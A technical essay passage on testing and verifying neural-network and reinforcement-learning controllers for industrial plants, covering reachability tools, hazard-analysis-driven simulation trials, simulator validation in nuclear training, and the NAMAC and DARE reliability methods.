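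Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the tools calculate larger ones that are guaranteed to contain them. With this over-approximation, the tools never miss a real danger, but they can report one that doesn't exist. For example, a tank ten metres deep starts with 4 to 6 metres of liquid. In each step, the inflow adds 2.5 metres and the controller releases half of the liquid present at the start of the step. The true level h becomes 0.5h + 2.5 and settles towards 5 metres. A crude tool calculates the level and the outflow as two separate ranges, without accounting for the fact that a high level always comes with a high outflow.

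| Step | True range of levels (m) | Range with the link forgotten (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 1 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.75 to 5.25 | 2.75 to 7.25 |
| 3 | 4.88 to 5.13 | 1.63 to 8.38 |
| 4 | 4.94 to 5.06 | −0.06 to 10.06 |

After four steps the crude tool reports that the tank may overflow and may run dry, although this controller is about as safe as a controller can be. Better tools track the link between level and outflow, or split the starting range into small pieces and analyse each one. Both methods take more computing time. A verdict of "safe" can be trusted within the model, but "possibly unsafe" may be a false alarm until somebody finds an actual unsafe run.

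*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the tools' annual friendly competition, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers took at most 12 inputs. The problems involve cars, aircraft, pendulums and spacecraft, but no process plants. The results of three of the tools on five of the harder tasks give an idea of the tools' limits.

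| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches its height | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proved | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot avoids obstacle, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoids obstacle, robust training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
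| Spacecraft keeps to its speed limit while docking | not proved | no result | not proved |

The docking controller was trained by reinforcement learning. Its simulated runs look stable, but the set that CORA calculates grows uncontrollably, much like the right-hand column for the tank. JuliaReach could prove that the craft keeps to the speed limit only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other craft, rather than to the size of the network. The solved and unsolved tasks were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them.

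The two robot controllers have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The second was trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points, and CORA took about 2 seconds to analyze it, compared with almost 7 minutes for the first. It therefore makes sense to plan for a proof before training if one is likely to be needed. After retraining, engineers have to repeat the calculation on the new network, but they can reuse the plant model and the rules.

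All the competition's tasks have a time limit, and the longest lasts 40 seconds. The number of control steps matters more than the number of seconds. A surge fills the buffer tank in 12 ten-second steps, but the same controller would make about 300,000 decisions in 35 days. To cover unlimited time, engineers look for a set of safe states that the plant can never leave. In the toy tank, every level between 4 and 6 metres leads to a level between 4.5 and 5.5, so one step of calculation proves that the level stays between 4 and 6 forever. Finding such a set for large networks and complicated plants is still a research problem.

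### The cooling towers at CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is one of the few places that have applied these methods to industrial equipment. Its engineers trained a neural network to imitate an optimising controller for cooling towers. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews what the laboratory verified.

The properties concerned the network's inputs and outputs. In the example Fink and colleagues explain, the question was whether the network can ever command a fan speed within a given range. The method is to try to prove that every input leads to a speed outside the range. A counterexample is an input that produces a speed within it.

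The proof covers only how the network turns one set of inputs into one command. It doesn't model the cooling tower, so it doesn't follow how the fan then affects the water or what the network does next. The proof is useful for ruling out a dead zone in the fan speeds, but it can't show that the water stays below a dangerous temperature. For the buffer tank, the equivalent would be a proof that the network can command "wide open".

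Checking a network alone is much easier than checking a whole control loop. Fink and colleagues report that the best tools for isolated networks have handled tens of thousands of neurons, far more than any controller in the 2026 competition. Some entries in a hazard table can be written as checks on the network alone. For example, "The controller never commands the valve open when the gauge reads low" relates one input to one output and needs no plant model. But STPA's entry refers to the true level, so a proof about the gauge reading does not cover cases where the gauge is wrong.

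### A verified car that still crashed

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, went further and compared a proof with the real machine. They used reinforcement learning to train networks that steer a small racing car through hallways at up to about 2.4 metres per second. The car's only sensor is a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the walls along many rays.

The rule was that a car starting anywhere in a band 20 centimetres wide must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough for one right-angle turn. The tool, Verisig, split the starting band into slices of half a centimetre or less. It proved the rule for 10 of the 12 networks that used 21 rays. With 41 rays it nearly finished one network (2 of its 100 slices were still running after 24 hours), and with 61 rays, out of the full scanner's 1,081, it finished none. These results are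 six years old, but the controllers in the 2026 competition still have fewer inputs than any of these networks.

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the verified networks on the real car. After they covered all the reflective surfaces in the hallway, the car drove safely in roughly 90 per cent of runs. It crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered.

The proofs were correct for their model, which assumed that every ray returns the true distance to a wall. A real ray can bounce off a shiny surface and return a false distance. When Ivanov and colleagues put similar patterns of faulty rays into the simulation, the simulated car behaved unsafely too. In terms of the buffer tank's table, the proofs covered only the rows where the sensor is accurate. A competent hazard analysis would have listed false distance readings as a cause, so here it would have served as a check on the proof. The ninety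 per cent figure comes from one car in one building and doesn't transfer to a plant, but proofs about plant controllers probably also overstate safety, because engineers model equipment as if it works correctly.

### The plant model and the choice of rules

A plant model can undermine a proof even if it includes every relevant fault. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target zone on time, but a fourth, immrax, found that the same controller fails. The results differed because immrax modelled the network as responding continuously, while the other tools had it act every 0.05 seconds, as the task specified. Since such a small idealisation can reverse a result, engineers have to justify each one with evidence from the plant.

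A faulty controller can also pass a proof if the model's assumptions alone guarantee safety. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives the example of a car that must stop before an obstacle. The modeller assumes that stopping is always possible at the start and that the car never travels further than its braking distance between two decisions. These assumptions keep the car safe whatever the controller does.

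The same mistake is possible with the buffer tank. If the model includes the high-level trip and assumes it never fails, "the tank never overflows" is true for every possible controller. A proof of this rule is valid, but it shows only that the trip prevents overflow. A simple test is to replace the controller in the model with one that may do anything at any time. If the rule still holds, the proof provides no evidence about the real controller.

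Formal proof also doesn't check whether the list of rules is complete. The tank's rules came from two hazards, overflowing and running dry. If the downstream unit trips when its feed changes too quickly, a learned controller that keeps abruptly opening and shutting the outlet valve could shut that unit down while holding a perfect level and passing every proof.

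## Simulated trials that provoke unsafe control actions

When a network is too large or a plant too complicated for a proof, simulated runs are most of the evidence engineers can get before the controller moves a real valve. The trained controller receives readings from a simulated plant and sends back commands, so a run needs no mathematical description of the network. But each run covers only one case, so the choice of cases matters, and a hazard analysis is a good source of them.

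### From a table entry to a trial

In the first row of the buffer tank's table, the controller fails to open the outlet valve further while the level is high, a surge is under way and the gauge is stuck. A trial of that row could go like this:

1. Start the simulated tank at the high mark, with the gauge frozen at mid-scale.
2. Begin a surge that brings in three cubic metres a minute more than the valve lets out.
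3. Run the trained controller for at least two minutes (12 of its ten-second steps) with the high-level trip switched off, so that it can't hide the controller's mistakes.
4. Record whether the controller opened the valve, and whether the tank overflowed.

Testers need both observations in step 4, because the four possible results mean different things.

| Outlet valve | Tank | What the testers learn |
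|---|---|---|
| not opened | overflows | The entry is real for this controller. |
| not opened | does not overflow | The controller can fail in this way, but either the run was not the worst case or the entry is wrong about the tank. |
| opened | does not overflow | The run did not provoke the action. |
| opened | overflows | Something else went wrong, such as a late opening or an undersized valve, and the list may lack it. |

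The last result is the most valuable because it can add an entry to the list. A tester who watched only the valve would record that run as a pass.

It also helps to replace the controller in the trial with a script that never opens the valve. This checks whether the missing command floods the tank, and the result still holds after retraining the controller.

### Grid, random and steered search

The table row doesn't specify how large the surge is, when the gauge froze or what it read at the time. Testers have to pick values, and they have three main ways to do it.

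A grid search runs the simulation with every combination of a few fixed values for each quantity. Ten values for each of the three quantities make 1,000 runs. A grid is good for locating a threshold, such as the surge at which the tank starts to overflow. However, each additional quantity multiplies the number of runs by ten, and the grid can miss failures between its points. A learned rule that fails only when the tank is 88 per cent full would pass on a grid that tests 85 and 90.

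Random sampling draws the values by chance. If a fraction q of all the possible cases ends in failure, the probability that N runs include at least one failure is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

If a failure occurs in one case out of a thousand, 1,000 randomly drawn runs have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and about 3,000 runs have a 95 per cent chance. The number of runs needed doesn't grow with the number of quantities varied. If the draws also match how often surges and faults happen in the plant, the share of failed runs estimates the failure rate in service. Danko, Frutiger and colleagues (2017) combined this kind of sampling, known as Monte Carlo, with dynamic simulation in a HAZOP study.

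A steered search uses the results so far to choose the next run. It scores each run by how close it came to the hazard, for example by the smallest gap between the liquid and the rim, then changes the surge and the gauge fault to shrink that gap. This can find rare failures in far fewer runs. However, the share of runs that fail no longer estimates the failure rate without a correction, because the search favours conditions that are likely to cause failure. A steered search can also keep finding one kind of failure and never reach another. If it finds no failures, testers should plant a known fault in the controller and check whether the search finds it.

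### RL-STPA on a delivery drone

The RL-STPA study by Senczyszyn and colleagues is the most complete example of a hazard analysis that leads to trials of a trained controller. The controller flies a simulated package-delivery drone in a forest, so the study provides evidence about the method but not about plants.

Senczyszyn and colleagues could not divide the network into separate control functions, so they looked at successful flights and divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the network on the whole mission for 20 million time steps but tested it one phase at a time. In the avoidance test, the drone starts a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a target on the other side.

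They then treated "obstacle avoidance" as one control action and derived four unsafe versions of it: the drone doesn't avoid an obstacle, avoids one that isn't there, avoids a real one too late, or avoids a real one too weakly. To find out when these happen, they proposed disturbing the drone over the following ranges.

| Disturbed part | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensors | random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5; up to half the field of view blocked; delay of up to 5 frames |
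| Actuators | noise of up to 0.5; lag of up to 5 time steps |
| Surroundings | wind of up to 40 miles an hour (18 m/s); fog density from 0 to 1; moving obstacles |

Seven of these are numerical ranges. Testing every combination of only five values per range would require 5⁷ = 78,125 conditions, or more than 1.5 million runs at 20 runs per condition. The published results cover six conditions: one tree at five wind speeds, and a cluster of three trees in still air.

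| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

Performance collapses between 4.5 and 9 m/s, and the grid has no points in that range. A few runs at 6 or 7 m/s would have been more informative than the runs at 18 m/s. Senczyszyn and colleagues list adaptive search, which would concentrate runs in such regions, as future work.

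The results also don't cover combinations of conditions, such as three trees in a wind, which may matter most. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on drone landing, reports that failure rates rose by up to 60 per cent under combined disturbances when training had not prepared the controller for them.

The trials confirmed one of the four entries on the hazard list, since Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to avoidance that was too weak. In the wind, the drone also sometimes steered too hard, and no entry covers too much avoidance near a real tree. The entry for avoiding an obstacle that isn't there is still untested, because every reported run had a tree in it.

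### What counted as a success

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the controller is "safe for deployment" in conditions close to its basic training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. Their results don't support this. At 4.5 m/s, one run in 20 failed, and even the perfect score in still air is compatible with a true failure rate of about 14 per cent.

The scoring is a more serious problem. The first hazard on their list is the drone coming closer to an obstacle than their minimum separation of 0.25 metres. This happened in the baseline runs, with a single tree and no wind, but those runs still counted as successes because the drone got past the tree without a loss. The paper does not report how many of the 20 runs broke the limit.

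Passing a tree at ten centimetres in still air is a hazard in STPA's worst-case sense, since a gust could supply the rest. By the study's own hazard list, then, the trials had found the hazard in the mildest conditions they included. The equivalent for the buffer tank would be to count spills and ignore every time the liquid rose past the trip point. (Senczyszyn and colleagues evidently saw the close passes as a defect, because they changed the reward to penalise them in the next round of training.)

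They already had a better score. To assess the avoidance phase, they used the penalty

$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\min} - d}{d_{\min}}$$

where d is the measured distance to the obstacle and d_min is the required 0.25 metres. A pass at ten centimetres scores −3, and one that just keeps the limit scores 0. With this number for every run, readers could have seen how near the "successes" came to a collision. A steered search could have used it too.

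The paper omits the results of retraining for lack of space. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a talk from the previous September (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), reports that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent. The slides don't give the number of runs, how close the retrained drone came to the trees or whether it still flew as well in still air. They also label the baseline "Minimum Separation Maintained", which contradicts the later paper, though the two may describe different runs.

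Much of the procedure would carry over to a process plant, though the percentages would not. A plant also has phases, such as startup, steady production, a change of product and shutdown. A surge in the feed would correspond to wind, a lost transmitter to a blocked field of view, and a slow analyser to a delayed frame. Two weaknesses would probably matter more in a plant. Phases drawn from successful runs don't include recovery from an upset, when operators most need to know what the controller will do. Also, a test that starts each phase from a tidy state doesn't cover the other states the controller's own startup may leave the plant in.

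### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

Chang, Kwon and Kwon (2024), in *STPA-RL*, use a similar name for a different idea. They train a controller, rather than test one, so that its mistakes will supply loss scenarios for an ordinary system, in this case the screen doors on a railway platform.

Chang and colleagues' model has four door positions, three train states (stopped, ready to leave or moving) and an obstacle that is present or absent. That makes 24 states, and the two commands, "open" and "close", bring the total to 48 pairs of state and command, half of which count as hazardous. The learner gets a point for each safe command and a penalty for each unsafe one. After training, they ran it for 1,000 episodes and collected the paths that ended in a hazard. Starting from four hazards and 11 unsafe control actions, they obtained 38 loss scenarios, each consisting of the last safe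 step and the hazardous step that followed. In one, the doors are opening beside a stopped train. They open fully, the train becomes ready to leave, and the controller commands "open" again when it should close them.

The learner is rewarded for staying safe, so the paths into danger that the method finds come from mistakes that remain after training, not from a deliberate search for failures. The most common hazard, at 38 per cent, was doors left open on a train about to depart. Chang and colleagues suggest using such frequencies to decide which hazards need attention first. But the frequencies describe one learner after a given amount of training, and there is no reason to expect a real door controller to make the same mistakes in the same proportions. With only 48 pairs in the model, a model checker could also list every path without any learning.

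The scoring is also wrong here. The first hazard on the list is a door that opens while the train is moving, but the reward treats "open" as safe whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the train is moving. One of the 38 scenarios therefore begins with the doors of a moving train starting to open, which is scored as a safe step. The scoring counts a hazard only when the obstacle disappears and the doors keep opening. Anyone who reads the path can see the mistake, which is a reason for people to inspect individual runs as well as the totals.

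Testers would steer the search towards failure by giving the learner control of the disturbances and rewarding it for causing harm. On the tank, it would choose the inflow and the gauge faults, and its reward would rise with the level. *Application of reinforcement learning to deduce nuclear power plant severe accident scenario* (2024) moves in this direction. It addresses a gap in conventional probabilistic analysis, which can identify the order of component failures but has difficulty assessing how the timing of each one affects the accident.

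### HAZOP deviations in process simulators

Chemical engineers have been running HAZOP deviations in simulators for at least 20 years. *Combining HAZOP with dynamic simulation* (2006) presented programs for teaching safety that simulated deviations in a reactor to find the values at which they become dangerous. These studies mostly test the part of an entry that concerns the plant, which is whether the deviation leads to the hazard.

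A HAZOP team can describe a deviation with a guide word such as "less", but a simulation also requires its size. Janošovský, Danko and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Software Tool for Hazard Identification Based on Process Simulation*, turned "more", "less", "none" and "reverse" into deviations of specific sizes and ran them in Aspen HYSYS, a commercial process simulator. For a reactor that makes propylene glycol, "less cooling water" became dangerous at a reduction of 34 per cent, when the temperature passed the 97 °C limit. In an ammonia plant, production practically stopped once the feed was at least 25 per cent colder than intended. Warming the feed to its normal temperature did not restore production, so operators would have had to restart the reactor.

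Janošovský and colleagues discovered this by running the deviations twice, in descending and then in ascending order. Trials of a controller should likewise remove the disturbance at the end of the run, since a plant that survives an upset may not return to normal by itself. In the same study, when HYSYS could not find a solution for the glycol reactor, it switched the chemical reaction off and reported temperatures below freezing. An automated check that only looked for high temperatures would have passed those runs.

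Those simulations compared steady states. In *Use of LOPA and HAZOP Concepts for Complex Automated Hazard Identification*, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2019) simulated a glycol reactor over time, with a conventional proportional-integral controller that corrected the temperature by adjusting the flow of cooling water. They changed the feed of propylene oxide in four ways and gave each result a risk score.

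| Change in feed | Result with the controller running | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| +30% | no serious consequence | 3 |
| +66% | temperature reaches the safety limit | 3 |
| +120% | short-term oscillations | 6 |
| −17% | irreversible oscillations | 24 |

The smallest change, a reduction in feed, had the worst result. A HAZOP team could easily assume that a reduction is safe because less feed means less heat. Danko and colleagues ran this deviation with and without the controller and found that the controller started the oscillation by moving the cooling water to a flow at which the reactor can't settle. This happened without any part failing, which is the kind of hazard STPA is meant to find. The comparison is easy to repeat in other analyses. If a hazard appears only when the controller is running, the controller is part of the cause. The result is also a reason to test small disturbances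 instead of assuming they are safer than large ones.

The best count of confirmed and refuted entries comes from de Azevedo, de Souza and Pinto (2022), in *Process Hazard Analysis Based on Modeling and Simulation Tools*. They modelled a reactor that makes polypropylene powder suspended in liquid propylene. If more than half of the mixture becomes solid, the suspension can collapse and damage the reactor. They identified 38 failure modes across 13 devices or streams. A team of four held a conventional HAZOP in two sessions of two hours, without seeing the simulations.

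After merging duplicates, de Azevedo and colleagues compared 31 distinct hazard scenarios. In about half, the team and the simulation reached the same result. In about a third, they started from the same cause, but their results differed on its effect on safety. In the remaining sixth or so, the difference seems to have been in which causes each method found.

The team was generally more pessimistic than the simulations, and sometimes overestimated a hazard because it lacked numbers. Less often, it missed how a hazard would develop. But it also thought of causes missing from the list of device failures, and of long-term effects and problems with restarting that the simulations did not cover. In about 60 per cent of the cases with large differences, the team had doubted its own answer and asked for a simulation. The other 40 per cent are more worrying, because nobody would have known to check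 them.

The simulation work took months and the HAZOP took hours. De Azevedo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the team's judgement and simulating only the complicated scenarios. In the published peer review, one reviewer still doubted that the method was more efficient, because experts have to interpret the simulation results anyway. The reviewer also asked how the method avoids simulating states that could never occur in the plant, and De Azevedo and colleagues replied that experts would discard them afterwards. Experts must therefore judge whether an alarming run is realistic, much as they must with VTT's counterexamples.

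*A simulation based engineering method to support HAZOP studies* generates scenarios from the ways equipment can fail, runs them and ranks them by how strongly the plant responds, so a HAZOP team can start with the worst. *Toward HAZOP 4.0 approach for managing the complexities* addresses the usual HAZOP assumption that only one failure happens at a time. That assumption is risky for the buffer tank, which overflows only when there is both a stuck gauge and a surge. They don't have to begin together, because a gauge that jammed a week earlier is still stuck when the surge arrives.

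A plant may already have a suitable simulator. *Dynamic simulation for process hazard analysis* (2024) describes a failure analysis run on the operator training simulator of a working catalytic cracking complex, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. It recommends that people with experience of operations, process engineering, safety and simulation first work out what the simulator can and can't represent.

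### The missing trials of learned plant controllers

All of these plant studies used conventional control or none. Studies of learned systems have rarely included trials. Of the 31 papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues, four derived test cases from the hazard analysis. The systems they studied included cars, ships, drones and robots, but no process plants. Hazard analyses of learned plant controllers do exist. In *Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System*, Kwon, Kim and Koo (2020) applied STPA to an artificial intelligence system that they were developing at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute to start up and shut down a nuclear plant. However, no published study seems to have run a learned controller against the hazard list for a reactor or distillation column and counted the entries confirmed, refuted and added.

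Such a study would not be hard to set up. A learned controller could replace the conventional one in the glycol reactor of Danko and colleagues and face the same four changes in feed, plus a random sample of others. The testers would have to repeat the runs after every retraining, which can change thousands of the network's parameters at once. De Azevedo and colleagues found that even a small adjustment to a conventional controller can change the outcome of a failure. In their model, the suspension collapsed when a purge valve suddenly opened fully, because the controller of the propylene feed reacted too slowly. The outcome was different when they divided one of that controller's tuning parameters by ten.

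## Whether the simulator or digital twin can be believed

A simulated trial tests a controller against the simulator's equations, so if the equations are wrong, a controller that would cause a spill in the real plant can pass. Some mistakes are obvious, such as the one that let the simulated glycol reactor drop below freezing. But a simulated tank that drains 20 per cent too fast looks normal, so somebody has to compare the model with the plant. The nuclear industry has detailed rules for this comparison, written for operator training simulators.

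### The tests for a full-scope simulator

A full-scope simulator is a copy of one plant's control room connected to a computer model of the plant. US rules require it to model the systems operators handle from the control room and to let them use the plant's own procedures, according to NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022), an early staff draft. An instructor at a separate station sets the starting conditions, introduces malfunctions and collects data.

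The US standard for these simulators is ANSI/ANS-3.5. Its current edition, ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), covers only simulators used to train and examine operators. In April 2026, NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) proposed to endorse this edition for examining candidates for an operator's licence, retraining licensed operators, and giving candidates the experience they need with controls that affect the nuclear reaction, but not for testing automatic controllers.

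The American Nuclear Society (2019), which publishes the standard, lists five kinds of performance test. They cover steady operation, transients (periods when conditions change quickly), training scenarios, the reactor core, and real events at the plant. NRC staff explained the pass criteria of the 1998 edition to simulator owners in 2003 and 2004. In steady operation, certain readings must be within 2 per cent of the plant's. In a transient, the readings must move in the right direction, and the simulator must produce exactly the same alarms and automatic actions as the plant would. For events deep in the emergency procedures, the staff accepted that a detailed comparison of curves "may not be practical". Experts can then judge whether the alarms and the direction of the readings are what they would expect.

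Suppose a surge fills the real buffer tank in two minutes and the simulated one in four. In both, the level rises, the high-level alarm sounds and the trip acts, so the simulator meets all the criteria for a transient. Operators could learn the right response on it, but an analyst who used it to set the time limit for opening the valve would get a limit twice as long as the real tank allows.

The test against real events is probably the most useful of the five for a hazard analysis. After an event at the plant, staff rerun it on the simulator and check that the simulated sequence matches the real one. The NRC draft encourages owners to do this within 120 days. However, many plants now run steadily through a whole fuel cycle, as the American Nuclear Society observes, so they have few events to compare.

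### Where a learned controller can leave the tested range

These tests mostly follow the plant's procedures. NRC staff let owners count a training scenario as a malfunction test only if the crew follows the procedures. A learned controller isn't bound by them. It may move a valve every ten seconds or hold a flow that no operator would choose, and nobody will have compared the simulator with the plant under those conditions.

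The 2018 edition also lets owners choose which malfunctions to simulate, based on their analysis of what operators need to learn. The American Nuclear Society removed the list that earlier editions had required because many of the malfunctions on it did not apply to new reactor designs. An owner might leave out a gauge that reads ten per cent low, since an experienced operator would cross-check it, but the false reading could cause serious errors in a network's output. The working group also considered accidents like Fukushima and long scenarios, but left them out of the standard's scope.

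The automatic shutdown of the emergency cooling pump is a good case for testing what a training simulator might omit. Until the day of the event, a simulator could have left out the leaking steam valve and still matched every reading the operators could see.

The NRC draft states that the quality assurance rules for a plant's safety equipment don't apply to training simulators, which is reasonable when they are used for training. Engineers who want to use a simulator's output as safety evidence would have to provide that assurance themselves.

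Training a controller on a simulator creates a further problem, because the training favours the simulator's mistakes. Suppose it compares n control policies that would all do equally well in the plant, and the simulator misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Training keeps the policy with the best simulated score. On average, the simulator overrates that policy by

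$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_1,\dots,e_n)\right] \approx \begin{cases} 1.54\,\sigma & n = 10 \\ 3.24\,\sigma & n = 1000 \end{cases}$$

Real policies differ in quality and their errors are related, so the numbers are only illustrative. But a longer search tends to find policies that exploit errors in the model. Testing the chosen policy on the same simulator doesn't reveal this, because the policy gets the same inflated score again.

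Researchers have trained controllers on compact nuclear simulators, which model a plant in less detail than full-scope ones. Lee and colleagues, for example, built a system that raises a reactor's power using reinforcement learning and written rules. Others have applied STPA to nuclear systems but seem to have checked the results without a simulator. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysed the backup cooling of the spent fuel pool at Loviisa in Finland and compared the findings with the plant's existing risk model. STPA found all 40 component failure modes in that model and described the operator errors in more detail. That agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the plant itself. The cooling system also has no automatic controller to test, since people set the valves and start the pump. Koivisto cites a 2024 STPA of the feedwater system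 at Olkiluoto 1 and 2, also in Finland. Running a learned controller's listed unsafe control actions on a full-scope simulator would be a more direct test than any of these, but there seems to be no published example.

### NAMAC and its model of EBR-II

The best-documented case of learned models in a simulated reactor is the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), a research system that recommends actions to operators. It relies on digital twins, which are models of a particular plant kept in step with its measurements. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, describe a version for the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that shut down in 1994. Two pumps drove sodium through its core. If one of them slows down, NAMAC looks for a way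 to compensate with the other:

1. A diagnosis twin, which is a neural network, estimates quantities that sensors can't easily measure, such as the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel.
2. A strategy inventory lists the pump adjustments that are still possible.
3. A prognosis twin forecasts the effect of each adjustment.
4. A strategy assessment ranks the forecasts by safety and operating goals.
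5. A discrepancy checker later compares the reactor's behaviour with the forecast and calls for a shutdown if they differ too much.

Lin and colleagues generated the training data by simulating about 12,000 transients with a model of EBR-II in GOTHIC, a program that calculates flows and temperatures. They report that engineers had benchmarked the model against loss-of-flow tests on the real reactor. *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions*, a journal article on networks of this kind, cites a 2020 benchmark against two tests, SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R.

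The tests match NAMAC's task only loosely. In both tests the experimenters switched off both primary pumps, whereas in NAMAC's scenarios one pump fails while the other speeds up, and in the worst cases sodium flows backwards through the weaker pump. The tests are therefore good evidence about how the core heats and cools as flow dies away, but weaker evidence about two pumps working against each other, which is what NAMAC has to manage.

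The twins can also fail to reproduce the simulator's results. Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 1,024 transients with one pump at 50 per cent of normal. A feedforward network uses only the current readings, while a recurrent network also uses recent ones. They tested both on other sizes of malfunction, with and without random noise of 0.1 per cent (about 0.4 °C) on the sodium temperature above the core. The table gives the typical error in °C, calculated as the square root of their mean squared errors.

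| Size of malfunction | Feedforward | Recurrent | Feedforward, noisy | Recurrent, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in training) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 13.8 |
| 25% | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| 75% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

On clean data the recurrent network is clearly better, especially away from the training conditions. But in the training conditions, less than half a degree of noise on one sensor makes its error about ten times larger. Lin and colleagues chose it anyway because it was less affected by noise on the other two sensors, and in separate studies with four inputs it stayed accurate despite noise and drift. An error of 14 °C is also within their general limit of 5 per cent, or about 30 °C for the fuel. Still, testing the twins only on GOTHIC's clean output would have missed this weakness.

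### DARE: scoring a prediction by its closeness to training data

If a network is reliable only near its training data, it would be useful to know how near each new case is. That is the purpose of Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE), a method from Idaho National Laboratory. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, tested it on a diagnosis twin from NAMAC. With the method's default settings, the score of a prediction works out as

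$$r = Q \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_i, \qquad K_i = 0.2^{\,2 d_i}, \qquad d_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\ell_j}\right)^2}$$

Here Q is the network's success rate on its training data, and N is the number of nearby training points to compare. Δ_ij is the difference between the new case and training point i in quantity j (a temperature, for example). The developer chooses the interpolation length ℓ_j, which sets how far from training points the network is treated as reliable. K is 1 when the new case coincides with a training point and falls towards 0 as the new case gets farther away.

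A case that differs from all its neighbours only in one temperature, by 4.3 °C, has an average K of 0.5 with an interpolation length of 20 °C and 0.2 with a length of 10 °C.

The comparison includes the network's output as well as its inputs. Shorthill and colleagues give the example of a sodium temperature of 520 °C and a flow of 350 kg/s, both well covered by the training data. If the network then predicts a fuel temperature of 690 °C, the score is zero, because no training point with similar inputs had a fuel temperature near that.

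The twin in the test estimated the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from those two inputs. It was trained on 125 simulated transients, in which one pump slowed down by different amounts and at different speeds. Shorthill and colleagues then ran three test sets of 255 transients each. The first covered the same range as the training data, the second included hotter fuel (up to 728 °C, against 698 °C in training), and the third had colder fuel. Every transient had 2,000 time steps, so the twin made 510,000 predictions per set.

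A prediction counted as correct if it was within ±10 °C of the simulated temperature. DARE accepted a prediction if its score was above 0.5, a threshold that Shorthill and colleagues call arbitrary. They set Q to 1 so that the score depended only on closeness, and used three neighbours and interpolation lengths of 20 °C and 20 kg/s.

They measured two kinds of failure. "Degrade" is the share of correct predictions that DARE rejects, and "peril" is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong:

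$$\text{degrade} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}, \qquad \text{peril} = \frac{FP}{FP + TP}$$

TP is the number of correct predictions accepted, FN the number of correct ones rejected, and FP the number of wrong ones accepted. (The text at one point describes a false positive as a wrong prediction that DARE rejects, but the formula for peril makes sense only if DARE accepts it.)

| Test set | Wrong predictions without DARE | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong predictions accepted |
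|---|---|---|---|
| Same range as training | 15.7% | 10.8% | 0 |
| Hotter | 21.3% | 59.9% | 0 |
| Colder | 23.8% | 46.0% | 0 |

The 59.9 per cent for the hotter set corrects the 68.4 per cent reported by Shorthill and colleagues. Their figure treats all 348,923 rejected predictions as correct, but by their own count the unfiltered network made 108,590 errors in that set. If DARE accepted none of those errors, the rejections include all of them, and DARE rejected 240,333 of the 401,410 correct predictions.

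Some other figures are also inconsistent. The two tables of counts for the first set differ by 180 errors, and the unfiltered network has a perfect score on the colder set despite 121,195 errors there. These discrepancies don't change the general pattern, but they make the reported "0" less certain.

The result of no wrong predictions accepted also depends on the interpolation lengths. When Shorthill and colleagues optimised the lengths on the training data, they got 26.8 kg/s and 22.8 °C, again with no wrong predictions accepted. On the first test set, these slightly longer lengths let through about 500 wrong predictions according to the paper's text, or about 8,000 if the 2 per cent in the accompanying table is right. Shorthill and colleagues recommend lengths somewhat shorter than the optimum, to leave a margin.

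Whenever DARE rejects a prediction, the plant must rely on something else, such as a conventional controller. In the hotter set this would have happened for 68 per cent of all predictions, and operators most need an estimate when the fuel is hot. *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) uses a different measure of coverage, and its version of NAMAC calls for a shutdown if the reactor is outside that coverage at a scheduled check. This is sensible where shutting down is safe, but it could be expensive if the measure rejects as many good predictions as DARE did.

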